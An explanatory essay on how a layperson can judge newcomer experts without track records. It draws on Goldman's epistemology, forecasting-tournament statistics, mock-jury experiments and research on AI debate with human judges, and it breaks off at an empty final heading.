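# How to judge whether a newcomer or young expert can be trusted when there is no track record

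## Why is a track record the best evidence, and what is left without one?

People take most of what they believe about medicine, law, money and politics from others who know more than they do. Often the adviser has a track record, like a mechanic who has fixed the car before. Sometimes there is none, because the adviser is new, her questions take decades to settle, or the person asking cannot get access to her results. Philosophers have long discussed how an outsider should choose whom to believe in such cases. More recently, psychologists have added measurements, mostly from forecasting competitions.

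Suppose the owner of a small import firm has to decide in January whether to fill her warehouse ahead of a possible tariff. Her two analysts, Ana and Ben, are both a year out of university. Ana puts the chance of a tariff by June at 70%, and Ben puts it at 40%. Filling the warehouse makes financial sense at Ana's figure but not at Ben's. The owner knows little about trade politics, and neither analyst has made a forecast whose outcome is known yet.

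The owner is the layperson, who must decide whom to trust without the expertise to check the answer. Ana and Ben are newcomers, with no past answers that anyone could compare with the truth. Philosophers usually call the person who chooses the "novice", which is confusing here because the owner may have run her firm for thirty years, while Ana and Ben are new.

### Goldman's problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers two experts who disagree and asks whether a layperson can justifiably trust one more than the other while remaining a layperson. The last condition makes the question hard. A scientist can test a colleague against her own opinions on the subject, but a layperson has no opinions, or none she would rely on, and lacks the time, money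 or ability to acquire better ones before she has to decide.

A general policy of believing people does not help either. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that we may accept what others tell us unless we have a reason not to. But the owner cannot act on both forecasts, so to choose between them she needs to learn something about Ana and Ben, or about what other people think.

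Goldman defines an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a field and the skills or methods to apply it to new questions. An expert must know more than the vast majority of people, but that is not enough, since someone who only avoids a few popular errors in a field where everybody else is badly wrong is not an expert. Reputation plays no part in the definition, so an unknown graduate may be an expert, while a charlatan whom everyone trusts is not.

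Grundmann argues in *Experts* that definitions based on true belief wrongly include people who rely on someone else's knowledge, even if the definitions also require a reliable ability to answer new questions. For example, Max knows no advanced mathematics, but he has a world-famous mathematician for a friend who immediately answers any question he asks. Max can therefore acquire any number of true mathematical beliefs without being a mathematician. Grundmann instead defines experts by the evidence they hold and their skill in reasoning from it, and requires that the result be good enough in absolute terms. It hardly matters to the owner whether Ana is good herself or has a good friend, as long as the friend keeps answering. It does matter if the friend moves away, and the owner could not see that risk in a list of Ana's past successes.

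Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts. She can consider the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's. She can ask how many other experts agree with each of them. She can find out how people who are able to judge expertise rate them, which includes looking at their degrees, accreditations and jobs, since somebody competent is supposed to have awarded these. She can look for interests and biases, such as a witness's stake in being hired again by the same side. Or she can check their track records by comparing their past answers with what turned out to be true. Goldman does not claim that the list is complete, and philosophers disagree about how well an outsider can judge the first four kinds of evidence. He thinks the track record may be the best of the five.

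### How anyone can check an expert afterwards

But if the owner cannot judge answers about trade politics, how can she judge old ones?

Goldman's solution distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth a layperson cannot check, from exoteric statements, whose truth she can. Some statements are esoteric because the layperson does not understand the vocabulary. Others she understands but still cannot assess, and these can become exoteric for someone in a better position to check them. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in the streets of Santa Fe will know.

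A layperson can write down a claim she can't yet check, wait until she can, and compare the claim with what she finds. If the same person is repeatedly right, she can infer that he has some information or method she lacks, even if she doesn't know what it is. She can judge repairs the same way. A driver who couldn't have identified the faulty part can see that the car starts after the mechanic replaces it and, ideally, that it starts sooner than cars nobody repaired.

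The inference depends on ruling out luck. Ana could get a yes-or-no question right by tossing a coin, and one coin-tosser in 32 gets five such questions right in a row. A large firm full of guessers will therefore contain a few with good records. Goldman's more persuasive cases have so many possible answers that nobody succeeds by guessing. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable sequence of steps among indefinitely many.

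A track record is special because a layperson can use it without following the expert's reasoning or taking a third person's word for it. Some other evidence depends on track records. A degree is useful evidence if the people who award it know their subject, and the layperson needs a reason to think they do. Goldman suggests that a layperson who has verified a few experts by their records can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

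### Why the record is so often missing

The simplest reason someone lacks a track record is youth. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, give the example of newly hired political and financial analysts, whose managers have little to go on until a record builds up. They also mention questions that resolve only far in the future, such as the impact of climate change or the emergence of disruptive technologies. An expert may retire before such questions resolve, so a sixty-year-old who forecasts the climate of 2100 is as untested on that question as a newcomer.

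In other cases the record exists but the layperson cannot access it. Goldman notes that a juror who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other in a civil trial has no opportunity to look up how often either has been right.

Some answers never become checkable by outsiders. Grundmann points out that many scientific confirmations happen in laboratories, in a form outsiders could not read, and that whole fields, such as history, mathematics and philosophy, do not make predictions. He includes politics among those fields, which seems too strict, since forecasting competitions have scored hundreds of political questions. Political track records are often scarce because the predictions are worded vaguely. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that a forecaster who seems to have been wrong can always reply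 that the event almost happened or still will. If Ana had told the owner only that a tariff was a real possibility, what happened in June would not have shown whether she was right.

### How much data a good record takes

Forecasts given as numbers are easy to score. The usual rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the tariff comes in, Ana, who said 0.7, scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and Ben, who said 0.4, scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.49 and Ben 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Some studies double these numbers, so the worst possible score is 2 and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

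One result of this kind is very weak evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast unrelated questions on which the true chance is always 70%. Ana always says 70%, and Ben always says 60%. Ben will have the better average score about 35% of the time after ten questions and about 12% of the time after a hundred. Ten percentage points is not a small difference between two advisers, but it takes more than a hundred questions to show it reliably.

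Real forecasters have produced records of about this length. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, won a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and was sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its recruits put probabilities on questions about world politics. Each season lasted roughly nine months and had over 100 questions, after which the project named the top 2% "superforecasters". Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise anyone with the resources to do the same: start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and wait for the results.

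For the *Small steps* study, Atanasov and colleagues tested how stable these scores are. They took 515 of the project's forecasters, who had tried 113 questions each on average, and split each person's questions at random into two halves. Forecasters chose their own questions and could score better by picking easy ones, so the researchers first rescaled each score against other people's scores on the same question. Scores on the two halves correlated at 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

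In the same study, a statistical model based on how often and how far people revised their forecasts, and whether they had been trained, accounted for 28% of the variation in accuracy on the fresh half of the questions. Adding their track record, meaning their scores on the other half, raised the figure to 57%.

Past accuracy predicts later accuracy less well as time passes. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) ranked the project's forecasters within each season and compared the ranks across consecutive seasons. The correlation was 0.37 between the second and third seasons (412 people) and 0.44 between the third and fourth (244 people). These figures leave out the top 2%, whom the project had moved into separate teams, and excluding the best people tends to lower a correlation. Even so, a season of answers seems to predict accuracy on other questions from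 the same months much better than accuracy in the following year. Among people who traded in a prediction market instead of stating probabilities, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18, perhaps because one large bet can decide a trader's rank for the season.

A record measures diligence as well as insight. When Atanasov and Himmelstein reanalysed the 515 forecasters, scores on people's first forecasts for each question correlated at 0.68 across the two halves, and scores on their last forecasts at 0.83. They suggest that some people reliably put more effort into updating. An owner who asks Ana only once, in January, gets her first forecast and none of her updates.

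### A yardstick for weaker signs

A correlation is hard to picture, and someone in the owner's position wants to know something more specific: if she goes by this sign, how often will she pick the better of the two? Call that the pairwise hit rate. It is the share of randomly chosen pairs in which the person who does better on the sign is also the more accurate one, and guessing gives 50%. If the sign and accuracy are both normally distributed (jointly so, to be strict), the hit rate depends only on the correlation r between them:

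hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from a little geometry. Take two people at random, and consider the gap between them on the sign and the gap between them on accuracy. Across all pairs these two gaps have the same correlation r. After rescaling, one can picture them as the shadows that a single arrow, pointing in a random direction, casts on two lines that meet at an angle whose cosine is r. The sign picks the wrong person when the two shadows point opposite ways, and this happens for a share arccos(r)/π of all directions. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula.

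A correlation of 0.2 gives about a 56% chance of picking the better of two people, 0.44 gives about 65%, and 0.75 gives about 77%. So even someone who uses 56 scored questions to predict results on 56 others from the same period will pick the wrong person in almost a quarter of pairs. In most of those pairs the two people will be close, so the mistake matters little.

These numbers understate the link with true skill, because the accuracy score being predicted is itself partly luck. The standard correction divides r by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the correlation between two equally long records of the same people. For the half-records, with a reliability of 0.75, this puts the correlation between record and underlying skill at 0.87, and the hit rate at 83%. The correction helps a weak sign only a little. A sign that correlates with such scores at 0.20 would correlate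 with skill at 0.23, which raises the hit rate from 56% to 57%. With a much noisier accuracy score, of reliability 0.4, the same 0.20 would become 0.32, for a hit rate of 60%.

Selecting people for a trait also weakens its correlation with accuracy, and the weaker correlation may be the right one to use here. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine a tournament that admits only people with IQs above 140, where IQ would correlate only weakly with accuracy. If the owner hired both Ana and Ben for their excellent degrees, she should not expect to learn much from those degrees about which of them to believe now.

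How strong are the signs that need no record? Atanasov and Himmelstein searched the research of roughly the previous decade and found 89 correlations in 16 manuscripts. They sorted the signs into five categories:

- past accuracy
- closeness to other people's answers, which one can compute before anyone knows the outcome
- behaviour while forecasting, such as how often people revise and how they write up their reasons
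- psychological traits, from reasoning tests to questionnaires about thinking style
- expertise, which covers knowledge tests, biographical facts and people's ratings of themselves

The median correlation, ignoring plus and minus signs, was 0.23 across all 89. It was 0.20 with the measures of past accuracy excluded, so the typical substitute for a track record picks the better of two people about 56% of the time.

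That median is a rough baseline. Atanasov and Himmelstein did not attempt a formal meta-analysis, because the studies differed too much in their questions, participants and ways of scoring accuracy. Ignoring plus and minus signs also makes useless measures look slightly better than they are, because they will still show small correlations by chance. Much of the evidence comes from the same few tournaments, and most of it concerns forecasts about geopolitics and economics by people who had reason to be as accurate as they could. To get comparable figures, Atanasov and Himmelstein ran a second study, in which they rebuilt about two dozen of the measures for the same 515 forecasters. When a measure came from the forecasts themselves, they computed it on one half of a person's questions and checked it against accuracy on the other half.

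The categories only partly match Goldman's list. Closeness to other people's answers resembles expert agreement, credentials fall under expertise, and the written reasons are the closest thing in the data to arguments. The categories hardly cover interests and biases, so evidence on those has to come from elsewhere. Psychological tests are not among Goldman's five sources, though he notes that a juror who did not see the crime could learn something about an eyewitness from a test of her eyesight.

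## What could a layperson learn by making rival experts debate?

The owner of the import firm has both of her analysts in the building, so she could have them debate in front of her. Goldman puts arguments first on his list of evidence, but he points out that a layperson often never hears them. An expert may state a conclusion without defending it, or defend it in a journal or at a conference, and the layperson then gets at most a few lines in a newspaper. In the best case, she watches a full debate, or reads a detailed account of one, in which the experts defend their own views and attack each other's. Goldman asks what the layperson may conclude from such a debate, but he doesn't discuss whether she should organise one herself, or under what rules.

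### Judging the argument or judging the arguer

Sometimes a layperson can accept an argument on its merits. Suppose Ben says that no tariff can take effect by June, because the law requires 180 days' notice and nobody has given any. The owner can read the law, look for a notice and count the days. If everything checks out, her reason to believe the conclusion doesn't depend on who Ben is. Goldman calls this direct argumentative justification. The hearer becomes justified in believing the conclusion because she becomes justified in believing the premises and in believing that they strongly support it.

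Experts seldom disagree for long about things a layperson could look up, so lasting disputes involve many premises she can't check. Even if she accepts them all, she can't tell how strongly they support the conclusion, because the experts will disagree about that too. She also doesn't know most of the objections that people in the field would raise, or how they would answer them. Goldman concludes that she will have a hard time using the arguments themselves to justify believing either expert, or even thinking one conclusion more likely than the other.

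The layperson may still learn something from how the two experts argue, which Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification. If one expert performs better in the debate, she infers that this expert probably knows more, because that would best explain the performance. She then infers that the expert who knows more is more likely to have reached a true conclusion. She can make both inferences without deciding whether any particular premise is true.

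Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that the layperson lacks those reasons. But she may have other reasons to think that one expert has better grounds than the other, just as a patient who can't read a scan may have good reason to think that the radiologist can.

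He calls a better performance a "(non-conclusive) indicator" of expertise and says that using it properly is a very delicate matter. He claims only that it seems possible for a layperson to get a reason of this kind from watching a debate, not that every layperson who watches one does.

### What counts as doing better

Goldman looks for a pattern of performance he calls dialectical superiority. Whenever Ben offers evidence against a tariff, Ana gives an apparent rebuttal, while Ben never replies to Ana's evidence for the tariff. The owner can't tell whether Ana's rebuttals are correct or how much Ana's unanswered evidence proves, but she can see that only Ana responds to the other side's evidence. A natural explanation is that Ana has more information about trade politics, or a better way of using it.

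Goldman distinguishes this from debating skill, and also from quickness and smoothness, which he considers far weaker signs. Ana may reply at once and without stumbling because she already knew Ben's points and had thought about them. But she may also be practiced at speaking, and Goldman notes that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

A debate is easiest for a layperson to judge when it is lopsided, but debates between experienced opponents rarely are, because both will have something to say about everything. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, suspects that disputes over climate change persist partly because both sides appear to give good arguments and replies.

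A layperson who counts unanswered points can also be misled by the format of the debate. No one can answer a new point made by the last speaker, and someone who makes twenty weak points in ten minutes will leave his opponent too little time to answer them all. The layperson can deal with this by refusing new points in the last round and limiting each side to, say, its three best arguments.

### The number she cannot judge

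Rebuttals aside, a deeper difficulty is that experts can agree on which way the evidence points but disagree about how strong it is. Suppose the owner next worries about a strike at the port she imports through. The dockworkers' contract is about to expire, and their union has just called a vote to authorise a strike. Ana and Ben agree that about 10% of such contract talks end in a strike, and that the vote makes one more likely. Ben thinks a union is 3 times as likely to call a vote like this when a strike is coming as when it isn't, while Ana thinks it is 12 times as likely.

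Ben and Ana can each get an answer from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Ben multiplies the 1 by 3 and gets odds of 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%. Ana multiplies the 1 by 12 and gets odds of 12 to 9, which is 12 chances in 21, or 57%.

The owner can follow every step and check the arithmetic by hand. Both analysts have reasoned correctly from what they believe. She would bring her orders forward at 57% but not at 25%, so her decision depends on whether the right number is nearer 3 or 12, and she doesn't know which.

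Suppose the owner hears Ana and Ben argue. Ana says that this union hasn't called such a vote in twenty years, and Ben replies that its new president is up for re-election and wants to look tough. Ana says that shipping lines are already diverting vessels, and Ben says that they do so every time a contract expires. All of these remarks are relevant and, as far as the owner knows, true, and neither expert has left a point unanswered. But much of what an expert knows, and a layperson doesn't, is how much each consideration should count, so the owner can come away with a longer list of considerations and still not know which should outweigh the others.

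She has still learned from the debate why the analysts' estimates of 25% and 57% differ. They agree about the base rate (how often such talks end in a strike) and disagree only about the vote.

### What a win is worth

If Ana wins the debate in Goldman's sense, the owner can use Bayes' rule again, this time to work out how likely she is to be the better forecaster. Suppose the owner starts at 50%, and the better forecaster wins 70% of debates against a worse one. Before the debate, there was a 35% chance that Ana was the better forecaster and would win, and a 15% chance that she was the worse one and would win anyway. Since she won, the chance that she is the better forecaster is 35 out of 50, or 70%.

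A pairwise hit rate of 70%, an invented figure, would make debate a very good sign, far above the 56% of the typical substitute for a track record. A realistic figure has to come from experiments on people who judge debates.

Now suppose that Ana was captain of her university's debating team, and that she wins 70% of her exchanges whether or not she is the better forecaster. Then she had a 35% chance of being better and winning, and also a 35% chance of being worse and winning. Her win therefore leaves the owner's estimate that Ana is better at 50%, where it started. How much the owner can learn from a win depends on how much more often Ana would win if she were the better forecaster than if she were the worse one.

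The owner may not know whether Ana's training makes her win or the better forecaster tends to win. If she thinks these are equally likely, one win for Ana raises her confidence that Ana is the better forecaster from 50% to 58%, and three in a row raise it to 65%. It can never get above 67%, however many exchanges Ana wins, because a trained debater would also win many in a row.

This covers only the first of Goldman's two inferences. The second, from greater expertise to a true conclusion, adds more uncertainty. Suppose that when two analysts disagree on a yes-or-no question, the better forecaster is right 60% of the time. If the owner is 70% sure that Ana is the better forecaster, the chance that Ana is right is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. So a debate may help the owner quite a lot in choosing which analyst to rely on over the next five years, but very little in deciding whether to fill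 the warehouse in January.

### Hired manner and prepared answers

Courts often face this problem, and the legal scholar Scott Brewer thinks they handle it badly. In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), he imagines mathematicians disagreeing about whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The two camps have heard each other's reasons and remain unconvinced, so someone asks a dozen non-mathematicians to listen to both and settle the question. Brewer finds American trials with opposing scientific witnesses disturbingly similar. Judges and jurors who can't follow the science go by credentials, reputation and demeanour, and he argues that this makes their choice "epistemically arbitrary". In his view, only someone who understands the aims and methods of science can avoid that.

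Brewer argues, and Goldman repeats in a footnote, that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. There was such a market in ancient Greece, where the sophists taught argument for a fee, and there is one now in legal systems where each side hires its own experts. Demeanour might be a useful sign among friends, but in court, lawyers have every reason to pick witnesses whom jurors will find convincing, and witnesses who want more of this work have every reason to become convincing. An ignorant witness may then look as assured as a knowledgeable one, leaving jurors with a 50% chance of choosing the right one.

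Brewer's objection is strongest against quickness and smoothness, which Goldman had already rated low. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* (2016), which discusses situations where the expert may have reasons to mislead, Alexander Guerrero argues that paid coaching can also teach someone to have an answer to every point, although that sounds harder. He thinks that people can learn to seem prepared without becoming more expert in any deep way, and that witnesses, salespeople and politicians regularly do. Since the layperson isn't judging the content of the replies, a good coach would train her expert to reply confidently to every objection, including those he can't answer.

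Guerrero's summary of Goldman mixes in factors that Goldman kept separate, such as whether a speaker seems rattled or talks fluently, but the point about the coach still holds. Goldman's layperson notices that Ana has offered an apparent rebuttal but can't tell whether it is a real one. If Ben exposes Ana's bluff, the layperson only hears Ben accuse Ana of bluffing and Ana deny it.

Guerrero also suggests that the best explanation for a strong performance may be preparation. This matters much more when somebody else writes the answers than when people prepare for themselves, because someone who has spent a month thinking about objections to her forecast has learned something about the subject. The owner has less to worry about here than a court does, since nobody is paying to coach Ana or Ben. Guerrero concedes that laypeople might be better off judging by appearances if they didn't have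 to worry about experts or their handlers exploiting them.

Even so, people who argue usually want something. Dan Sperber (2001), in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, calls Goldman's picture of argument too rosy. He argues that people evolved to argue partly because it lets them manipulate what others believe, so we should expect a good deal of falsehood even when argument is working normally. Two junior analysts competing for the owner's attention have a motive to win, whatever they think of the tariff.

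### Rules that might make a debate more informative

According to Canal (2025), in *Informante em potencial e epistemicamente responsável*, Goldman's 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World* gives eight conditions for good argument by a single speaker addressing an audience. Four concern the speaker, who should believe the conclusion, believe the premises, have good grounds for the premises, and choose premises that together strongly support the conclusion. The other four concern the audience. Some listeners should not already believe the conclusion, some should find the premises acceptable, the speaker should explain in terms listeners can understand how the premises support the conclusion, and the listeners should have no evidence of their own that defeats the argument.

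These are good rules for an honest speaker, but the owner can't enforce the ones that matter most. Canal discusses Goldman's example of a speaker who makes up an anecdote to persuade someone. The speaker breaks the first three rules but keeps the fourth, because the anecdote would support the conclusion if it were true. The audience just hears a convincing argument. A rule is useful to a layperson only if she can tell when someone breaks it.

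Guerrero, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, lists several faults in experts that can be visible to outsiders. He offers them as signs of a bad record over time, but a layperson can look for some of them in a single debate. An expert may repeat a claim without responding to a public refutation of it, quote people out of context, or misrepresent his opponents' views. The owner can test for misrepresentation by having Ben summarise Ana's case until Ana agrees that he has it right, and then having Ana do the same for Ben. A person who can't state the other side's best argument after several attempts probably hasn't understood it. Either of them could reject accurate summaries out of spite, so the owner should ask what exactly is wrong with each one.

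Longer exchanges help if the trouble is bluffing, because a coached answer may hold up for one round and fail when the opponent asks a follow-up question. They don't help much if one person is better at arguing, because the extra rounds only give the layperson a more precise measure of the same mixture of knowledge and debating skill. That problem caused the 67% ceiling above.

A written debate hides voice, posture and speed, which are the things Brewer worries about, and gives a slow thinker time to find her answer. The owner mainly wants to know who understands trade politics, and it's hard to see what she would learn about that from Ben's face. Jurors might learn something about a witness's honesty by watching him, and Wellborn's *Demeanor* describes several legal rules which assume that jurors and judges learn a great deal that way. The more serious drawback of writing is that the owner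 can't tell who wrote the answers. Half an hour of live questions about the text would help, since people usually struggle to explain sentences they didn't write.

The owner can check some of what the debaters say. Goldman calls statements that a layperson can verify exoteric, and those she cannot verify esoteric. A debate about a tariff will contain dozens of small exoteric claims, such as how a minister voted or how long the last tariff took to come into force. The owner should choose which claims to check after the debate, because speakers who know her choices in advance may take care over only those claims. Ten checks may be enough to learn something. Suppose a careless speaker gets 20% of such facts wrong and a careful one gets 5% wrong. The careful speaker has a 60% chance of passing all ten checks, and the careless one has an 11% chance. If the owner initially thought Ana equally likely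 to be careful or careless, ten correct facts would make her 85% confident that Ana is careful.

A careful speaker can still be wrong about the thing that matters. The checks mainly protect the owner against people who make things up, and passing them is not the same as having a track record in forecasting.

*Saying in advance what would change one's mind* seems to me the most useful of the four, because it can replace a number the layperson can't judge with one she can. In the port example, suppose Ana and Ben agree that 90% of strikes follow a vote. If a vote is 12 times as likely before a strike as before a settlement, as Ana thinks, then unions called a vote in only 7.5% of the talks that ended in a settlement. If it is 3 times as likely, as Ben thinks, they called one in 30% of them. The owner can't judge between 3 and 12, but she can have someone count the votes in news reports of 80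 past settlements. Ana should expect about 6 and Ben about 24. If the count is 20, then votes are 3.6 times as likely before a strike, and the chance of a strike is 29%, close to Ben's answer.

Before either expert hears the count, the owner should ask both of them which cases are comparable, what count would change their minds, and by how much. If Ana hears the count first, she can say that this union isn't like the others, and the owner won't know whether that is an excuse or a good point. If either expert says that nothing could change her mind, that is useful to know too.

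A clever speaker can get around this by naming a condition that nobody can check in time. An economist who promises to change his mind if growth is slower over the next decade risks very little. A test that resolves after the owner has to decide can't help her this January, though it may help her choose an adviser later. And sometimes there are no records of comparable cases to count.

### When one of the debaters is new

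Goldman's inference depends on a lack of knowledge being the best explanation of a weak performance. That is more plausible when the two speakers are equally used to arguing. Suppose the owner also brings in a consultant who has discussed trade policy on conference panels for twenty years, and has Ben debate him. The consultant will answer quickly because he has heard most of Ben's arguments before, and Goldman's explanation for this may even be right, since he is familiar with the arguments. But Ben may be hearing the consultant's favourite points for the first time. If he has no reply, he may know less about tariffs, or he may need an afternoon to think.

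Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Taken literally, that would mean the consultant's win is no evidence that he is the better forecaster. Suppose, less extremely, that the consultant would win 90% of the time if he were the better forecaster and 70% of the time if he were the worse one, and that the owner initially gives each a 50% chance of being better. If the consultant wins, the chance that he is the better forecaster rises only to 56%. If Ben wins, the chance that Ben is better rises to 75%. Ben's win would be surprising either way, but it is three times as likely if he is the better forecaster (30%) as if he is the worse one (10%).

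So the owner should trust Ben considerably more if he holds his own against the consultant, but a loss should barely change her opinion of him. It is easy to read too much into a loss because a one-sided debate is so vivid to watch.

The owner can also have both men submit their arguments in writing and give them a week to reply. The consultant then loses most of the advantage of having heard the arguments before, and Ben's silences mean more, since someone who still has no answer after a week probably doesn't have one. She should get a written forecast from each of them before they meet. Otherwise Ben, faced with a confident man thirty years older, may quietly move from 40% to 65%, and she will lose the only opinion that didn't come from the consultant.

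## Do people who watch experts argue pick the right one?

A layperson can learn whom to trust from who wins a debate only if the better-informed side wins more often in front of people who, like her, can't check the arguments. Researchers have tested this mainly in mock trials, where volunteers play jurors and hear opposing expert witnesses, and in debates between AI systems with human judges. In the most useful experiments, the researchers know which side is right because they wrote the case or chose questions with known answers.

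### Opposing experts in mock trials

A second expert influences people. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes an experiment in which 1,716 people read versions of a robbery trial. Without fingerprint evidence, 24% voted to convict. When a prosecution expert matched the prints to the defendant, 76% did. That fell to 58% when a defence expert called fingerprint analysis subjective, to 38% when the defence expert had examined the prints and found them inconclusive, and to 32% when the defence expert said they ruled the defendant out.

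Those numbers don't show whether anyone judged well, because the imaginary case had no right answer. If the first examiner was correct, the second undermined a sound case.

Researchers can test how accurately jurors judge experts by varying the quality of the evidence. The psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews her work on this in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one experiment, she and a colleague gave people a trial transcript in which a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in some versions criticised the research methods. The opposing testimony made people sceptical of both experts instead of helping them tell flawed research from sound. They convicted more often when the prosecution's expert testified, however good the defence's research was.

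Kovera's explanation is that the disagreement made jurors doubt that scientists generally accepted the research. A layperson who reacts this way may return to her original opinion. In a later experiment, an opposing expert did help when he used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and why they undermined the conclusion. Those jurors could follow the argument itself, so they didn't have to guess which expert knew more.

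In *Individual versus group decision making* (2017), Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene had people choose between two experts, which is closer to the import firm owner's problem. Thirty-two juries of six students each heard a recorded trial about a worker who blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at his workplace. One expert described a study that linked the chemicals to cancer in rats, and the other described a study that found no link. One study was sound, while the other had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. The researchers varied which side had the sound study. The experts had similar credentials and fees, so only the quality of the research gave jurors a reason to believe one over the other.

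Individually, the students leaned towards the sound expert, averaging about 16 on a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one). But only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the right verdict. The other 19 reached the wrong one or failed to agree within half an hour.

All the juries heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half also heard a lawyer name the problems with the flawed expert's study, which helped them tell the experts apart. After discussing the case, those jurors rated the sound expert's credibility at 5.07 out of 6 and the flawed expert's at 3.52. Jurors who hadn't heard the problems named rated the two experts 4.76 and 4.36, and before their discussion they had found the flawed expert slightly more credible.

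Juries were also more likely to reach the right verdict when the members who favoured the sound expert talked more about credentials and fees. The two experts hardly differed on either, so these points were useless as evidence, but they seem to have persuaded jurors who hadn't followed the science. The same arguments would presumably have worked just as well for the other side.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel reported in 1996 that mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's credentials when his testimony was complex. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, cite that result but found no consistent effect of education on verdicts in their own three studies, which had 1,853 mock jurors and a single expert on DNA evidence. The only consistent predictor of whether jurors sided with the expert was how satisfying they found the explanation, and a wrong explanation can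 be satisfying too.

In most of these experiments, the experts testify one after the other. Some courts have them testify together so they can answer each other, as Ana and Ben would in front of the owner. Kovera describes studies of this format in *Expert Evidence* but gives no results, because the analysis is still under way. The law professor Valerie Hans proposes that jurors take notes, ask questions and get tutorials on the science. Letting jurors ask questions might do some of what the lawyer did in the cancer trial, if one of them thinks to ask about a control group.

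### Advisers who choose what to say

Experimental economists have studied a simpler situation, in which advisers with opposed interests decide for themselves whether to tell the truth, with mixed results. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competing experts told the truth often enough to improve listeners' decisions, contrary to what they had expected from game theory. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) reported that competition between experts did not by itself bring unsophisticated listeners up to the level of sophisticated ones.

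Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari ran an experiment comparing decisions made with one adviser and with two. The two advisers both knew the facts, wanted opposite decisions and could misreport at a cost. Adding the second adviser didn't improve decisions. This may be because the advisers sent their messages privately, so neither could point out what was wrong with the other's, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

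### Two AI systems and a human judge

Goldman's idea was that a layperson can learn which of two experts knows more by watching them argue. The closest tests of this idea come from research on AI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human picks the answer that seems right. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

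Early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiments, judges answered questions about a long text, and short debates didn't make them more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. In 2024, human judges in a study by Khan and colleagues answered up to 88% of such questions correctly, and judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

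Judges rarely have strong opinions about a short story they haven't read, so to test people who already held views on the topic, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false and how sure she was. She then either watched two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o model argue opposite sides for three rounds or heard one copy argue a randomly chosen side. In both formats she could ask questions, then answered again at the end.

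Judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debates and 70.1% after. Hearing the single adviser did not help, as they were right 61.4% of the time before and 60.0% after.

Debates raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% for judges with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. With a single adviser, mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Among judges who started with the right answer and then heard the adviser argue for the wrong one, only 39.5% of the mainstream group kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics were harder to persuade. For sceptics alone, the gap between debate and the adviser could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups in how much better debate was than the adviser.

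### How bad the single adviser was

An adviser who argues for the wrong answer about half the time is not hard to beat, but the published figures can be used to estimate how judges would do with a better one. Judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when he argued against it. If those rates held for an adviser who was right 70% of the time, judges would be right in 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%, or about 70% of cases, the same as after a debate. If he were right 80% of the time, they would do better than after a debate.

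So someone who already has an adviser with a good track record gains little by staging a debate. But a newcomer may be right 80% of the time or 50%, and the listener can't tell which. A second newcomer arguing the other side limits the damage if the first is unreliable.

### The 2026 replication with humans

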